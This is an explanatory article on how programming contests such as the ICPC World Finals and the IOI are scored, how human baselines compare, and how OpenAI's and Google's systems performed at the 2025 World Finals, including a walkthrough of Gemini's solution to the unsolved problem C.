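# Programming competitions as a measure of AI coding ability

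## How programming contests are run and scored

Competitive programming is a timed sport in which contestants write short programs to solve problems, mostly mathematical or logical ones, and a computer checks each program. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university students, traces its roots to 1970 and held its first championship round in 1977. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, has run since 1989, and websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder hold public rounds all year. AI developers adopted these contests as a test because every round produces a set of problems and a ranked list of the people who tried them. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems overtook the best human contestants. How much a result means depends on the rules, which differ a good deal between contests.

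### A problem and its hidden tests

In an invented problem, a warehouse holds n parcels of known weight, and a trolley carries two parcels at a time, up to a total weight of W. The program must read n, W and the weights, then print the number of pairs the trolley can carry. With weights 3, 5, 6 and 9 and a limit of 11, the answer is 3 (the pairs are 3 and 5, 3 and 6, and 5 and 6). The problem statement would include a sample like this, limits on the input (say, n up to 200,000 and weights up to one billion) and a time limit of two seconds per test.

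The obvious program checks every pair. It gives the right answer and finishes instantly on the sample, but 200,000 parcels make about 20 billion pairs, which would take 20 seconds at a billion pairs a second. A better program first sorts the weights, which takes a few million steps, and then repeatedly checks whether the lightest and heaviest remaining parcels fit together. If they don't, the heaviest fits with none of the others, so the program discards it. If they do, the lightest also fits with every parcel in between, so the program counts all those pairs at once and discards the lightest. Each check removes a parcel, so the program needs fewer than 200,000 checks, which take a small fraction of a second. Most of the difficulty is in finding this shortcut, and the code is perhaps ten lines long.

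The judge, the software that grades submissions, runs each program on test inputs that contestants cannot see. For the warehouse, sensible organisers would include a single parcel (answer 0), a list of identical weights and several lists of the full 200,000. The slow program fails on the long lists. So does a fast program that keeps its count in an ordinary 32-bit integer, which cannot go much above 2.1 billion, when the true count may be 20 billion. At its World Finals, ICPC gives one of four reasons for rejecting a program: compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer.

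For problems with many right answers, such as finding a shortest route through a maze, the organisers write an extra checking program called a special judge. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that submits model-written programs to Codeforces, puts the share of such problems at about 30%. It also reports that organisers often design hidden tests to break plausible but faulty solutions. A faulty program that passes all the tests still counts as correct.

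### The ICPC and its tie-break

At the ICPC World Finals, each team of three students from one university shares one computer for five hours. ICPC sets ten or more problems, accepts programs in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Python, and bars contestants from bringing their own electronic devices. It ranks teams first by solve count, the number of problems for which they submitted a program that passed every test, and gives no partial credit for programs that pass only some tests.

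Many teams solve the same number of problems, so ICPC ranks tied teams by penalty time. Each solved problem adds the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the team's first accepted program, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem (compilation errors don't count). Unsolved problems add nothing, however many attempts the team made. If two teams are still tied, the one whose last accepted program came earlier ranks higher.

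The 2025 ICPC World Finals brought 139 teams to Baku on 4 September (UBC Computer Science, *UBC Competitive Programming team places 1st in Canada in ICPC World Finals*, 2025). St. Petersburg State University won by solving eleven of the twelve problems. Each cell on an ICPC scoreboard gives attempts and minutes, so "4/122" means a team solved the problem on its fourth attempt, after 122 minutes (KTH, *Explanation of the scoring and scoreboard in ACM-ICPC contests*). The champion's row on the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) works out as follows:

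| Problem | Minute accepted | Earlier rejections | Minutes charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 255 | 1 | 275 |
| B | 53 | 1 | 73 |
| D | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| E | 150 | 2 | 190 |
| F | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| G | 298 | 2 | 338 |
| H | 195 | 1 | 215 |
| I | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| J | 81 | 1 | 101 |
| K | 128 | 2 | 168 |
| L | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 1,278 | 10 | 1,478 |

The acceptance times for the team's eleven solutions sum to 1,278 minutes, and ten rejections at 20 minutes each add 200. The total of 1,478 was the largest penalty time of any team in the hall, but the team still won because nobody else solved eleven problems. Problem G decided the title, because without it the team would have had ten solutions and 1,140 minutes, 24 minutes behind the University of Tokyo's ten solutions in 1,116. The team solved G on its third attempt, two minutes before the end.

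On the same scoreboard, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign finished 20th after sixteen unsuccessful attempts at problem G, which added nothing to its penalty time because the team never solved the problem. Fourteen teams solved nine problems each and took every place from 4th to 17th, so the tie-break decided their order. It could also have decided their medals. Under the 2026 rules, ICPC gives gold to the first four teams, silver to the next six and bronze to the ten after that, so a team that solved nine problems could have earned any of the three. Tsinghua University came fourth and Peking University fifth, 22 minutes apart.

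### Partial credit, points and open-ended scores

The IOI tests individuals and gives credit for incomplete solutions. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to solve three tasks in C++. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum total of 600. The organisers divide a task into subtasks, which are typically the same problem with easier limits. In the warehouse problem, a subtask with at most 2,000 parcels might be worth 30 points, and the slow program would be fast enough to earn them because it would have only about two million pairs to check.

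At the IOI, a program's score on a subtask is normally its worst result on any test in that subtask, and the contestant keeps their best score on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the 2026 IOI rules, one program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks, a second scores 0 and 40, and the contestant receives 70 (30 + 40). A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per task and loses no points for rejected ones, so guessing is much less risky than at the ICPC.

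Medals depend on rank, with no fixed passing score. According to IOI's *Regulations* (2024), the gold threshold is the highest score that at least one twelfth of contestants reach. The silver threshold is set the same way at one quarter of contestants, and the bronze at one half. In a field of 360 without ties, that means 30 gold medals, 60 silver and 90 bronze. Harder tasks lower the thresholds but leave the number of medals about the same. The winner of the 2026 olympiad in Tashkent, which had nearly 400 contestants, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026), more than 100 points below the maximum. "Gold-medal level" covers about one contestant in twelve at the IOI, but four teams among 139 on the ICPC's scale.

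AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs two kinds of competition. Its algorithm contests, like the ICPC, use problems with checkable right answers, but each problem has its own point value. In Beginner Contest 380, which lasted 100 minutes, the easiest of the seven problems was worth 100 points and the hardest 575. A contestant who solved only the hardest would finish above one who solved the two easiest, which were worth 300 together. The tie-break also adds less time than the ICPC's. Grand Contest 005 used the time at which a contestant reached their final score, plus five minutes per incorrect attempt. By that method, the St. Petersburg team's 1,478 minutes would become 298 plus 50, or 348, because only the last solution's time counts.

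The site's heuristic contests use optimization problems for which finding the optimal solution is difficult, according to the announcements in *atcoder_official's blog*. A warehouse problem, for example, might involve planning the shortest tour past a thousand shelves. Each program receives a score based on how short its tour is, and the best score wins. Such a contest ranks entrants against each other, but it has no equivalent of solving every problem.

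Codeforces holds contests often. Quan and colleagues collected 54 of them, with 387 problems, from the six months between May and November 2024. That is about two a week, excluding rounds reserved for the strongest division. The site sorts rounds into four divisions by difficulty. It also calculates a rating for every contestant and uses it to decide which divisions they can compete in for rating.

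### Ratings

That number is an Elo-type rating, after a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. A contestant gains points by finishing above people whom the ratings favoured, and loses points by finishing below people whom the ratings placed lower. The gap between two ratings gives a probability. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

$$P(\text{A outperforms B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

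The formula gives 50% for equal ratings, about 76% for a 200-point lead (according to notes from the University at Buffalo), and about 91% for a 400-point lead. It uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A Codeforces rating of 2000 therefore has no direct relation to a chess rating of 2000, or to an AtCoder rating, since each describes standing within a separate group of people.

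A chess game has only two players, but a Codeforces round ranks thousands. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes how Codeforces and TopCoder, another contest site, built their own rating systems by extending Elo's simple formulas to many players. To predict a contestant's place, these systems add up each opponent's chance of finishing ahead. Suppose a contestant rated 1600 meets three others, rated 1400, 1600 and 1800. Their chances of finishing ahead are 0.24, 0.50 and 0.76, which sum to 1.5, so on average 1.5 people finish ahead and the expected place is 2.5. Finishing first would raise the contestant's rating. Researchers can estimate an AI model's rating by finding the rating whose expected place matches the model's finishing place.

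Codeforces problems have ratings too. Quan and colleagues define a problem rated 1900 as one that contestants with the same rating have an even chance of solving the first time they see it.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Outside live contests, researchers more often report how frequently a model's programs are correct. A language model normally chooses its output partly at random, so it can produce many different programs for one problem. The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled program is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is. If each program for a given problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

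$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If p is 20%, pass@10 is about 89%. A benchmark averages this score over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. Suppose one model has a 20% chance on every problem, while another always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 20%, but the first has a pass@10 of about 89% and the second has a pass@10 of 20%.

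A system can achieve a high pass@k without being able to pick out its correct program. At the ICPC, each wrong guess adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team eventually solves the problem. Quan and colleagues prefer a contest rating to pass@k partly because their rating penalises failed attempts before a success. It also gives more credit for harder problems. The IOI is closer to pass@k, since a contestant can submit 50 programs for a task and keep the best result.

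### Why evaluators use contests, and whom they compare with

Contests appeal to evaluators in large part because their problems are new. A language model learns from text collected up to some date, and if that text included a test problem or its solution, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Evaluators call this contamination, and a contest held after that date largely avoids it. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. The olympiad releases four new contests a year, and the researchers update their test with the newest season to give agents unseen problems. They chose a contest format over tasks from real software projects, where missing documentation and ambiguous requirements make it harder to tell why an agent failed. Automatic judging also makes a contest easy to rerun,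 since no expert has to read the code.

A human baseline is the human result that evaluators compare with an AI result, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. At the 2025 World Finals, the winner solved eleven problems, the fourth-placed team, which was the last to earn gold, solved nine, and the median team solved six. An AI system that solved seven would have beaten the median team but fallen two problems short of gold.

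That typical finalist is already unusual. By ICPC's figures, 60,948 students from 3,148 institutions entered its regional contests in the 2026 season, and the finals have room for at most 140 teams. That is 420 people, or about 0.7% of entrants. All the entrants had volunteered, and most had trained. The IOI admits up to four school students per country, aged twenty or under, whom each country selects through a test of programming and problem solving. Codeforces is open to anyone, but its rating list includes only people who choose to solve such puzzles in their spare time. None of these groups is a sample of working programmers. Caps on entry also keep some strong competitors out of the finals, such as a university's second-best team or a country's fifth-best student.

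Recent online rankings may include some people who had help from an AI model, because organisers have a hard time enforcing rules against it remotely. ICPC and IOI finalists compete in a supervised room without their own devices, while most AtCoder and Codeforces contestants compete from wherever they like. Under rules dated November 2024, which applied to Beginner Contest 380, AtCoder prohibited generative AI during contests. It announced further changes to its rules on generative AI in June and October 2025.

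## What human teams have solved at the ICPC World Finals

Since 2004, the winning team at the ICPC World Finals has solved as few as six problems and as many as thirteen. These counts are an obvious benchmark for an AI system that attempts a World Finals problem set. Comparing the system with teams from the same year is fairly simple, because those teams all worked on the same problems for the same five hours. Comparing counts from different years is much harder, because the judges write a new set for each contest and its difficulty isn't standardized.

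### The finals from 2017 to 2025

Because of the pandemic and the war in Gaza, ICPC held no finals in 2020 or 2023, and in April 2024 it ran two separate finals side by side in Luxor, Egypt. In the table below, the rows for 2021 and 2022 come from the results archive CPHOF and the others from ICPC's scoreboards. The gold cutoff is the number of problems the fourth-placed team solved, and the last column gives the places of the teams that solved exactly nine problems.

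| Finals | Teams | Problems | Winner | Gold cutoff | Median team | Problems nobody solved | Places with nine solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Rapid City | 128 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6–7 |
| 2018, Beijing | 140 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019, Porto | 135 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 2021, Moscow | 117 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 12–16 |
| 2022, Dhaka | 132 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3–7 |
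| 2024, Luxor (46th) | 124 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2–7 |
| 2024, Luxor (47th) | 130 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1–5 |
| 2024, Astana | 141 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1–4 |
| 2025, Baku | 139 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4–17 |

Teams with nine solves won the title outright in Beijing and on the tie-break in Astana, but placed no higher than 12th in Moscow, where the set had fifteen problems. The same number of solves can earn different places even when the sets are the same size. ICPC's Astana scoreboard lists Peking University as champion with nine solves and 935 penalty minutes. A year later in Baku, Peking solved nine again, with 887 penalty minutes, and came fifth. St. Petersburg State University rose from 22nd place with seven solves in Astana to champion with eleven in Baku.

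Each of these nine finals had at least one problem that no team solved. All of those problems were solvable, since ICPC promises that its judges will have solved every problem in both Java and C++. But very few teams tried some of them. ICPC's 2018 scoreboard shows that the 140 teams made one attempt in total at "Uncrossed Knight's Tour" and four at "Conquer the World". In 2025, four teams tried Problem C, once each. Most teams use their five hours on problems they expect to solve and leave the rest largely untouched.

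Teams made serious attempts at other unsolved problems. In Porto, the University of Warsaw made eleven of the eighteen attempts at problem C, according to ICPC's 2019 scoreboard. In Dhaka, the champions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried "Guardians of the Gallery" nineteen times. In an interview published by MIT, the team said its overall strategy was to put correctness ahead of speed, because an incorrect program could waste a lot of time. Team members also alternated coding and checked each other's solutions so that their one computer was never idle. The nineteen failed attempts are more consistent with this cautious strategy than they seem, since none of them added penalty time.

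### ITMO's full set in 2015

One human team has solved an entire modern World Finals problem set. In Marrakesh on 20 May 2015, ITMO University of St. Petersburg solved all thirteen problems in a field of 128 teams. Kurtz (2015), writing as ICPC's media liaison, listed Moscow State University second, the University of Tokyo third and Tsinghua University fourth. ITMO has won more titles than any other university, seven between 2004 and 2017. No human team solved every problem in 2025 or at any of the other finals in the table.

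It is unclear whether ITMO was the first team to solve every problem at a World Finals. Communications of the ACM's *St. Petersburg National Research University ITMO Wins 2015 ACM-ICPC World Finals* (2015) calls it "the first team to solve all 13 problems", but an earlier team could have completed a shorter set, and early sets were much shorter. The contest from which ICPC grew, held at Texas A&M University in 1970, had three problems. The University of Houston won by solving all three, which neither the second- nor the third-placed team managed. That was a Texas championship, not a World Finals, but it shows how much less a full score can mean when the set is small. Confirming that ITMO was the first in the history of the finals would require the winner's count and the size of the set for every year back to 1977.

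By the 2000s the problem sets were larger, and winners left a good part of them unsolved. The winner solved 7 of 10 problems in 2004, 8 of 10 in 2005, 6 of 10 in 2006 and 8 of 10 in 2007. In 2003 the University of Warsaw solved nine, two more than the fourth-placed team, according to CLIST, a site that collects contest standings.

The years on either side of ITMO's perfect score are just as uneven:

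- In 2013 ITMO won with ten solves, one more than Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two more than the fourth-placed team (CLIST's *Standings ACM-ICPC 2013 World Finals July 3, 2013*).
- In 2014 St. Petersburg State University beat Moscow State University on time after each had solved seven, as Kurtz reported from Ekaterinburg. ITMO took a bronze medal.
- In 2015 ITMO solved thirteen.
- In 2016 the winner solved 11 of 13 and finished seven penalty minutes ahead of the runner-up, which had also solved eleven. ITMO solved nine and came seventh in CLIST's 2016 standings.
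- In 2017 ITMO won again, with 10 of 12.

The most problems solved by any team rose from seven in 2014 to thirteen in 2015, then fell to eleven. The world's best student programmers can't have improved that much in a year and then declined. A good team and an accessible set of problems probably both contributed to the 2015 score, but the score alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

### Why the counts do not track skill

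A simple model from educational testing, known as the Rasch model, makes the problem precise. It gives each team an ability and each problem a difficulty, and sets the chance that a team solves a problem to

$$P(\text{solve}) = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the Elo formula in different units, with a problem in place of the opponent. A team whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the team's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

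Suppose a team of ability 0 faces twelve problems: six of difficulty −2, three of difficulty 0 and three of difficulty 2. Adding up its chances of solving each one gives an expected solve count of 7.1. If the next year's judges make every problem one unit harder, a team of the same ability would expect to solve 5.3. A team one unit better would expect to solve 7.1 again, because the differences between ability and difficulty would be the same as the year before, so the solve counts would not show the improvement.

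A fall from 7.1 to 5.3 could mean harder problems, weaker teams or some of each, and the two scoreboards are not enough to tell which. Within one year, every team faces the same problems, so a higher count is evidence of a stronger team, but only weak evidence when the gap is small. If results on different problems are independent, the solve count of the team in this example has a standard deviation of 1.3, so the team could easily solve six problems on one day and eight on another.

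The field at the ICPC World Finals has changed, as have the problems. In 2004, 73 teams reached the finals from 3,150 that entered the earlier rounds. By 2018 there were 140 finalists. Admitting more teams can lower the median number of solves even if no team gets worse. Politics also affects who competes. Visa problems kept several teams away from the 2017 finals in Rapid City, and the final scoreboard lists five universities, including Sharif University of Technology in Iran, without a rank. The median rose from four solves in 2017 to six in 2025, which might reflect better training, easier problems or a different mix of finalists.

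### What could link one year to another

To compare years, researchers would need something whose value stayed fixed, or changed by a known amount, from one contest to the next. The clearest example is a problem used in both contests. Suppose 60% of one field and 50% of another solved the same problem under the same conditions. Assuming for simplicity that all teams within a field had equal ability, the model would put the first field ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.4 units. Several shared problems would give a steadier estimate, which would also place the unshared problems on a common scale. But ICPC cannot reuse problems, because it publishes them and contestants practise on them.

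The two Luxor finals are the most directly comparable because their problem sets overlapped. According to ICPC's scoreboards, the winner solved ten problems in the 46th finals and nine in the 47th, and the median team solved five in both. Comparing results on only the shared problems would show whether the two fields were equally strong or whether one faced an easier set. But both groups competed on the same day, so this would not help compare teams from 2015 or 2025.

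Repeat contestants are another possible link. Several team names appear in CPHOF's standings for both Moscow in 2021 and Dhaka in 2022. Purdue University's "Purdue RE" went from 3 solves out of 15 to 7 out of 12, while National Taiwan University's "waynedisonitau123" went from 8 out of 15 to 6 out of 12. Beijing Jiaotong University's "miemiemie" solved eight problems in 2024, according to CLIST's standings, and ten in 2025. The same name does not guarantee the same three students, so a proper study would have to check the line-ups. It would also have to allow for training, because contestants who return a year later are probably stronger, and treating their ability as fixed would make the later problem set look easier than it was. ICPC's eligibility rules also limit the data, because nobody can compete again after two World Finals.

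Independent difficulty ratings, like those Codeforces gives its own problems, would avoid some of these issues. If many rated Codeforces contestants attempted each World Finals set online, their results could put the sets on one scale. But the scale would be based on the results of individuals working at home, and a problem that suits one person with a computer may not suit a team of three sharing one. The scale could also drift over a decade, because Codeforces ratings are relative.

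An AI model with frozen weights offers a fourth possibility, since its ability stays the same from one set to the next. The obstacle is contamination, because the older sets have been public for years and a model trained on their solutions would make them look easier than they were for the contestants. The relative difficulty of problems might also differ between models and people. For example, whether a geometry problem with many special cases is harder than a problem that needs one clever observation could depend on whether a person or a model is solving them.

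### The 2025 set, problem by problem

The count has a different weakness within a single year, because some solves can be much harder than others. On ICPC's 2025 scoreboard, the 139 teams made 1,877 attempts, of which 887 were accepted. The table orders the twelve problems by how many teams solved them.

| Problem | Attempts | Teams that solved it | Minute of first accepted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
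| L | 193 | 138 | 6 |
| D | 170 | 138 | 14 |
| F | 273 | 135 | 17 |
| I | 211 | 135 | 23 |
| J | 287 | 128 | 35 |
| K | 154 | 72 | 69 |
| H | 278 | 66 | 71 |
| A | 130 | 45 | 73 |
| E | 74 | 20 | 113 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 53 |
| G | 31 | 2 | 270 |
| C | 4 | 0 | none |

Nearly every team solved problems L, D, F, I and J. The team in 70th place, the middle of the field, solved those five and K. Teams that solved nine problems had generally added H, A and E, and only 20 teams solved E. The hardest were B, G and C, which had ten accepted solutions in total. An extra solve at the top of the scoreboard is therefore much rarer than one near the bottom, though both raise the count by one.

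Of the fourteen teams tied on nine problems, twelve solved everything except B, C and G. The other two, Seoul National University and Arizona State University, solved B but not E. The fourteen teams differed mainly in speed. Tsinghua solved its nine in 174 minutes and no more in the remaining two hours, although it made one unsuccessful attempt at C and one at G. Arizona State got its ninth solution accepted at minute 298. If that program had failed, the team would have had eight solves and 1,013 penalty minutes, and would have dropped from 17th place to 28th.

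Small margins separated the tied teams. In CPHOF's standings for 2025, MIT placed eighth with 1,123 penalty minutes, the University of Science and Technology of China ninth with 1,128 and Seoul National tenth with 1,133. One more rejected attempt on any problem it solved would have moved MIT to tenth. Under the scheme that Kurtz reported for 2015, with four medals of each colour, that drop would have changed MIT's medal from silver to bronze. The five teams in places 13 to 17 would have received no medal under that scheme, despite solving as many problems as the last team to win gold. ICPC faced this difficulty at the 47th finals, where eleven teams tied on seven solved problems and only 40 penalty minutes separated 12th place from 16th. It later awarded additional bronze medals.

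A solve count also doesn't show how many attempts a team needed. In Astana, 53 teams solved problem A, and the judges rejected 489 submissions for it. The National University of Defense Technology solved it on its 28th attempt, eight minutes before the end. The 27 rejections added 540 minutes to its penalty time, but the problem still counted as one solve.

The 2025 results also fit a single scale of ability rather loosely. The eight teams that solved B finished anywhere from 1st to 63rd. St. Petersburg State solved it at minute 53, on its second attempt, and no other team solved it until KAIST at minute 159. The National University of Singapore, in 25th place, was the first team to solve G, on its first attempt, yet it failed six times at H, which 66 other teams solved. Only seven teams submitted anything for G. More teams might have solved it if they had spent their time differently. The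 Rasch model leaves this out because it treats each problem as a separate test, when a team that works on G has less time for the other problems.

Chance, choice of problems and particular strengths all affect how many problems a human team or an AI system solves. A system that solved C, G and B but failed at three of the easier problems would score nine, the same as Tsinghua, despite having done something no human team did that day. A list of the problems a system solved is therefore much more informative than the total.

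### Four human baselines for one AI score

The table shows how an AI system that solved nine, ten or twelve of the 2025 problems under the same time limit would compare with the median team, the gold cutoff, the champion and all 139 teams pooled. Nine equals the gold cutoff, and Google's and OpenAI's systems solved ten and twelve of these problems, respectively. The pool gets credit for any problem that at least one team solved.

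| Human baseline | Solves | AI with nine | AI with ten | AI with twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 6 | 3 ahead | 4 ahead | 6 ahead |
| Gold cutoff | 9 | Level | 1 ahead | 3 ahead |
| Champion | 11 | 2 behind | 1 behind | 1 ahead |
| All teams pooled | 11 | 2 behind | 1 behind | 1 ahead |

A system that solved nine problems would have beaten at least 122 of the 139 teams, but its exact rank would have depended on its penalty time. It would have placed fourth and earned gold with a penalty time below 865 minutes, and placed 18th with one above 1,331 minutes. If its developer reported nine solves without a penalty time, readers could not determine its medal result. The champion solved two more problems, so the claim that the system was better than the best humans would be wrong whatever its penalty time.

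With ten solves, the system would certainly have won a gold medal. Only three teams solved ten or more problems, so it would have finished second, third or fourth, depending on its time, and all of those places earn gold. It would still have lost to St. Petersburg State, so both "gold-medal level" and "below the best human team" would describe the result accurately.

A system that solved all twelve problems would beat every baseline in the table, regardless of penalty time. It would beat the champion by only one problem, C. No team solved C, but the whole field made only four attempts at it, so this is weaker evidence about human ability than hundreds of failed attempts would be. The system would have outperformed 139 teams that each had five hours and one shared computer. It would be wrong to conclude that people cannot solve C, because the judges had their own solutions to all twelve problems.

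St. Petersburg State, the 2025 champion, solved every problem that any team solved, so its count matched the pool's. The same was true of the champions in Beijing, Porto and Dhaka and at the 46th finals, which makes five of the nine finals since 2017. In Astana, the champion solved nine problems and the pool solved eleven. An AI system that solved ten there would have beaten every team but missed at least one problem that some team had solved.

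Even in 2025 the pool was much faster than the champion, St. Petersburg State. The times of the earliest accepted solutions by any team to the eleven problems add up to 744 minutes, compared with 1,278 for the champion before penalties for rejected attempts. The pool had solved ten problems by minute 113, and the champion reached ten at minute 255.

Which of these baselines is fair depends partly on how the AI system worked. The gold cutoff and the champion's result each reflect a team of three people who had to decide what to try, share a keyboard and bear the consequences of their mistakes. A system that runs hundreds of copies in parallel faces few of those constraints. In that respect it is closer to the pool of 139 teams, which is a human version of pass@k because a problem counts as solved if any team solves it. The analogy is imperfect because the pool submitted 1,877 programs and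 let the judge identify the correct ones, while an AI system under contest rules would have to choose among its own candidates before submitting. But if a system did get hundreds of submissions, its solve count should be compared with the pool's eleven, since a comparison with the champion alone would overstate its performance.

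## AI systems at the ICPC World Finals and the IOI

During the 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku, OpenAI and Google ran AI systems on the same twelve problems as the students. OpenAI's system solved all twelve and Google's solved ten, while the champions, St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven. Both AI entries were live, meaning the systems competed before the solutions were public, so neither could have learned them in training. At the IOI, AI developers have produced a live result in each of three successive years, which is the closest thing to a repeated measurement of AI at this level.

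### The two World Finals entries

Google entered the ICPC World Finals with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that follows several lines of reasoning at once. According to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), it competed remotely under ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers. It started ten minutes after the human teams and had the same five-hour limit. Several copies of the model, called agents, each proposed a solution to a problem, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised its solution based on all the agents' attempts. Google had also trained the model on some of the hardest programming problems it could find, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

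OpenAI described its entry in short public statements, several of which Willison (2025) collected on a software weblog. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental reasoning model that OpenAI did not name both wrote candidate programs. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit. For eleven problems, the first program submitted was correct, and GPT-5 had written it. The experimental model solved the last problem on the ninth submission. Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI researcher, later confirmed that the models could compile and test programs in a sandbox but had no internet access.

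Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on the project, said that OpenAI had trained no model specifically for the ICPC and had used no "bespoke test-time harness". He presumably meant that OpenAI built nothing special for this contest, since a setup in which one model picks from two models' programs is a harness in the ordinary sense of software that generates, selects and submits programs.

| | Google | OpenAI |
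|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10 | 12 |
| Models | Advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model |
| Time allowed | Five hours, from ten minutes after the teams' start | Five hours |
| Running code | Yes, in terminals | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Internet access | No separate statement; entry followed ICPC rules | None |
| Training aimed at contests | Reinforcement learning on very hard coding problems | None specific to the ICPC |
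| Processors, number of candidate programs, cost | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI submitted its programs directly to an official ICPC judge, which evaluated them alongside the students' programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng add that ICPC did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model. The solve count is therefore the best-supported part of Google's result. The description of how the system reached it, including how much it ran in parallel, comes only from the company.

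Google's system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. According to ICPC's scoreboard, the 139 human teams together had solved only five different problems by minute 45, and they solved a sixth at minute 53. Some of the system's lead must come from working in parallel, since a group of agents can start on all twelve problems in the first minute.

Lin and Cheng put the combined time for Gemini's ten solutions at 677 minutes, which would have earned second place. They don't say whether this includes 20-minute penalties for rejected programs, but it probably does. Without penalties, the two later solutions could account for at most 360 minutes, so the eight from the first 45 minutes would have to total at least 317. Gemini solved one of those eight, problem C, within half an hour, so the other seven would have to average at least 41 minutes, with most of them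 finished near the end of the 45 minutes.

Counting rejected programs or the late start would not change the ranking. The University of Tokyo, the fastest human team to solve ten problems, had a total time of 1,116 minutes, so Gemini would have stayed ahead even with 21 more rejections. Gemini's late start would add only ten minutes per problem. OpenAI's eight rejected programs would have added 160 minutes to its penalty time, but it would still have placed first.

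Google also tested a similar version of Gemini on older problem sets, and Lin and Cheng report gold-medal performance on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals. The 2023 set is presumably from the 47th finals, which ICPC held a year late in Luxor. These results are weaker evidence because the problems had been public for a year or more, and Google doesn't give scores, time limits or an account of what it did to keep the solutions out of the training data.

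### How Gemini solved problem C

The most discussed result was Gemini's solution to problem C, "Bride of Pipe Stream" (ICPC, 2025), the only problem that no human team solved. Liquid flows down through an acyclic network of stations and ducts into a set of reservoirs. According to the solution archive *ICPC 2025*, each station may divide its incoming flow among its outgoing ducts in any proportions, while each duct passes its flow to lower stations and reservoirs in fixed percentages. The task is to choose the divisions so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible.

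Because a duct can be partly open, there are infinitely many settings, and a program can't try them all. It also can't treat the reservoirs separately, since sending more liquid to one usually means sending less to another. If the reservoirs are the same size, the one with the smallest inflow fills last, so the program must maximize the smallest inflow.

A small invented network shows the difficulty. One station has two ducts leading to reservoirs A, B and C.

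| | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duct | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Second duct | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Half the flow through each | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Sending everything through the first duct leaves B with 10% of the flow, and sending everything through the second leaves C with 20%. An even division raises the smallest share to 30%. A contestant could find that division by hand in a network this small, but with thousands of stations, each division affects many others further down.

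Gemini's approach, as Lin and Cheng describe it, was to give every reservoir a "priority value". Suppose the priorities are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A program can then look for the setting with the largest total inflow, counting each reservoir's inflow in proportion to its priority. This is much easier than the original task, because the program no longer has to balance the reservoirs against each other. It works upwards from the bottom of the network:

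1. A unit of liquid that reaches a reservoir is worth that reservoir's priority.
2. A unit entering a duct is worth the average value of the places the duct feeds, weighted by the duct's percentages.
3. A unit at a station is worth as much as it would be in the station's best outgoing duct, so the station sends everything there.

One pass gives the value at the top. This is dynamic programming, a standard technique in which a program solves small subproblems first and reuses their answers.

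The result is an upper limit on the original answer, because a weighted average of the inflows is never lower than the smallest inflow. If no setting has a weighted average above some number, no setting can have a smallest inflow above it. With equal priorities of one third in the example, both ducts are worth one third per unit, so the smallest share can't exceed 33.3%. Priorities of 0 for A, one third for B and two thirds for C make both ducts worth exactly 0.3, which lowers the limit to 30%. The even division achieves 30%, so it is optimal.

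The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees that such a match always exists here. If x stands for the inflows that some setting can produce and w for the priorities, then

$$\max_x \min_i x_i = \min_w \max_x \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The left side is the original problem, and the right side is the lowest upper limit. The theorem applies because any mixture of two settings is also a possible setting. Gemini therefore only had to search for the priorities that gave the lowest limit.

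That search is manageable because the limit is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, with no false low points. A ternary search checks two points, one third and two thirds of the way across the range, and discards the outer third next to the point with the higher value. After 50 rounds, the remaining range is less than two billionths of the original. With three reservoirs, two of the priorities determine the third, so Gemini nested one search inside another to choose those two. Fifty rounds at each level would take 10,000 passes through the network. With 10,000 connections, that is about 100 million steps, which an efficient program can finish in seconds.

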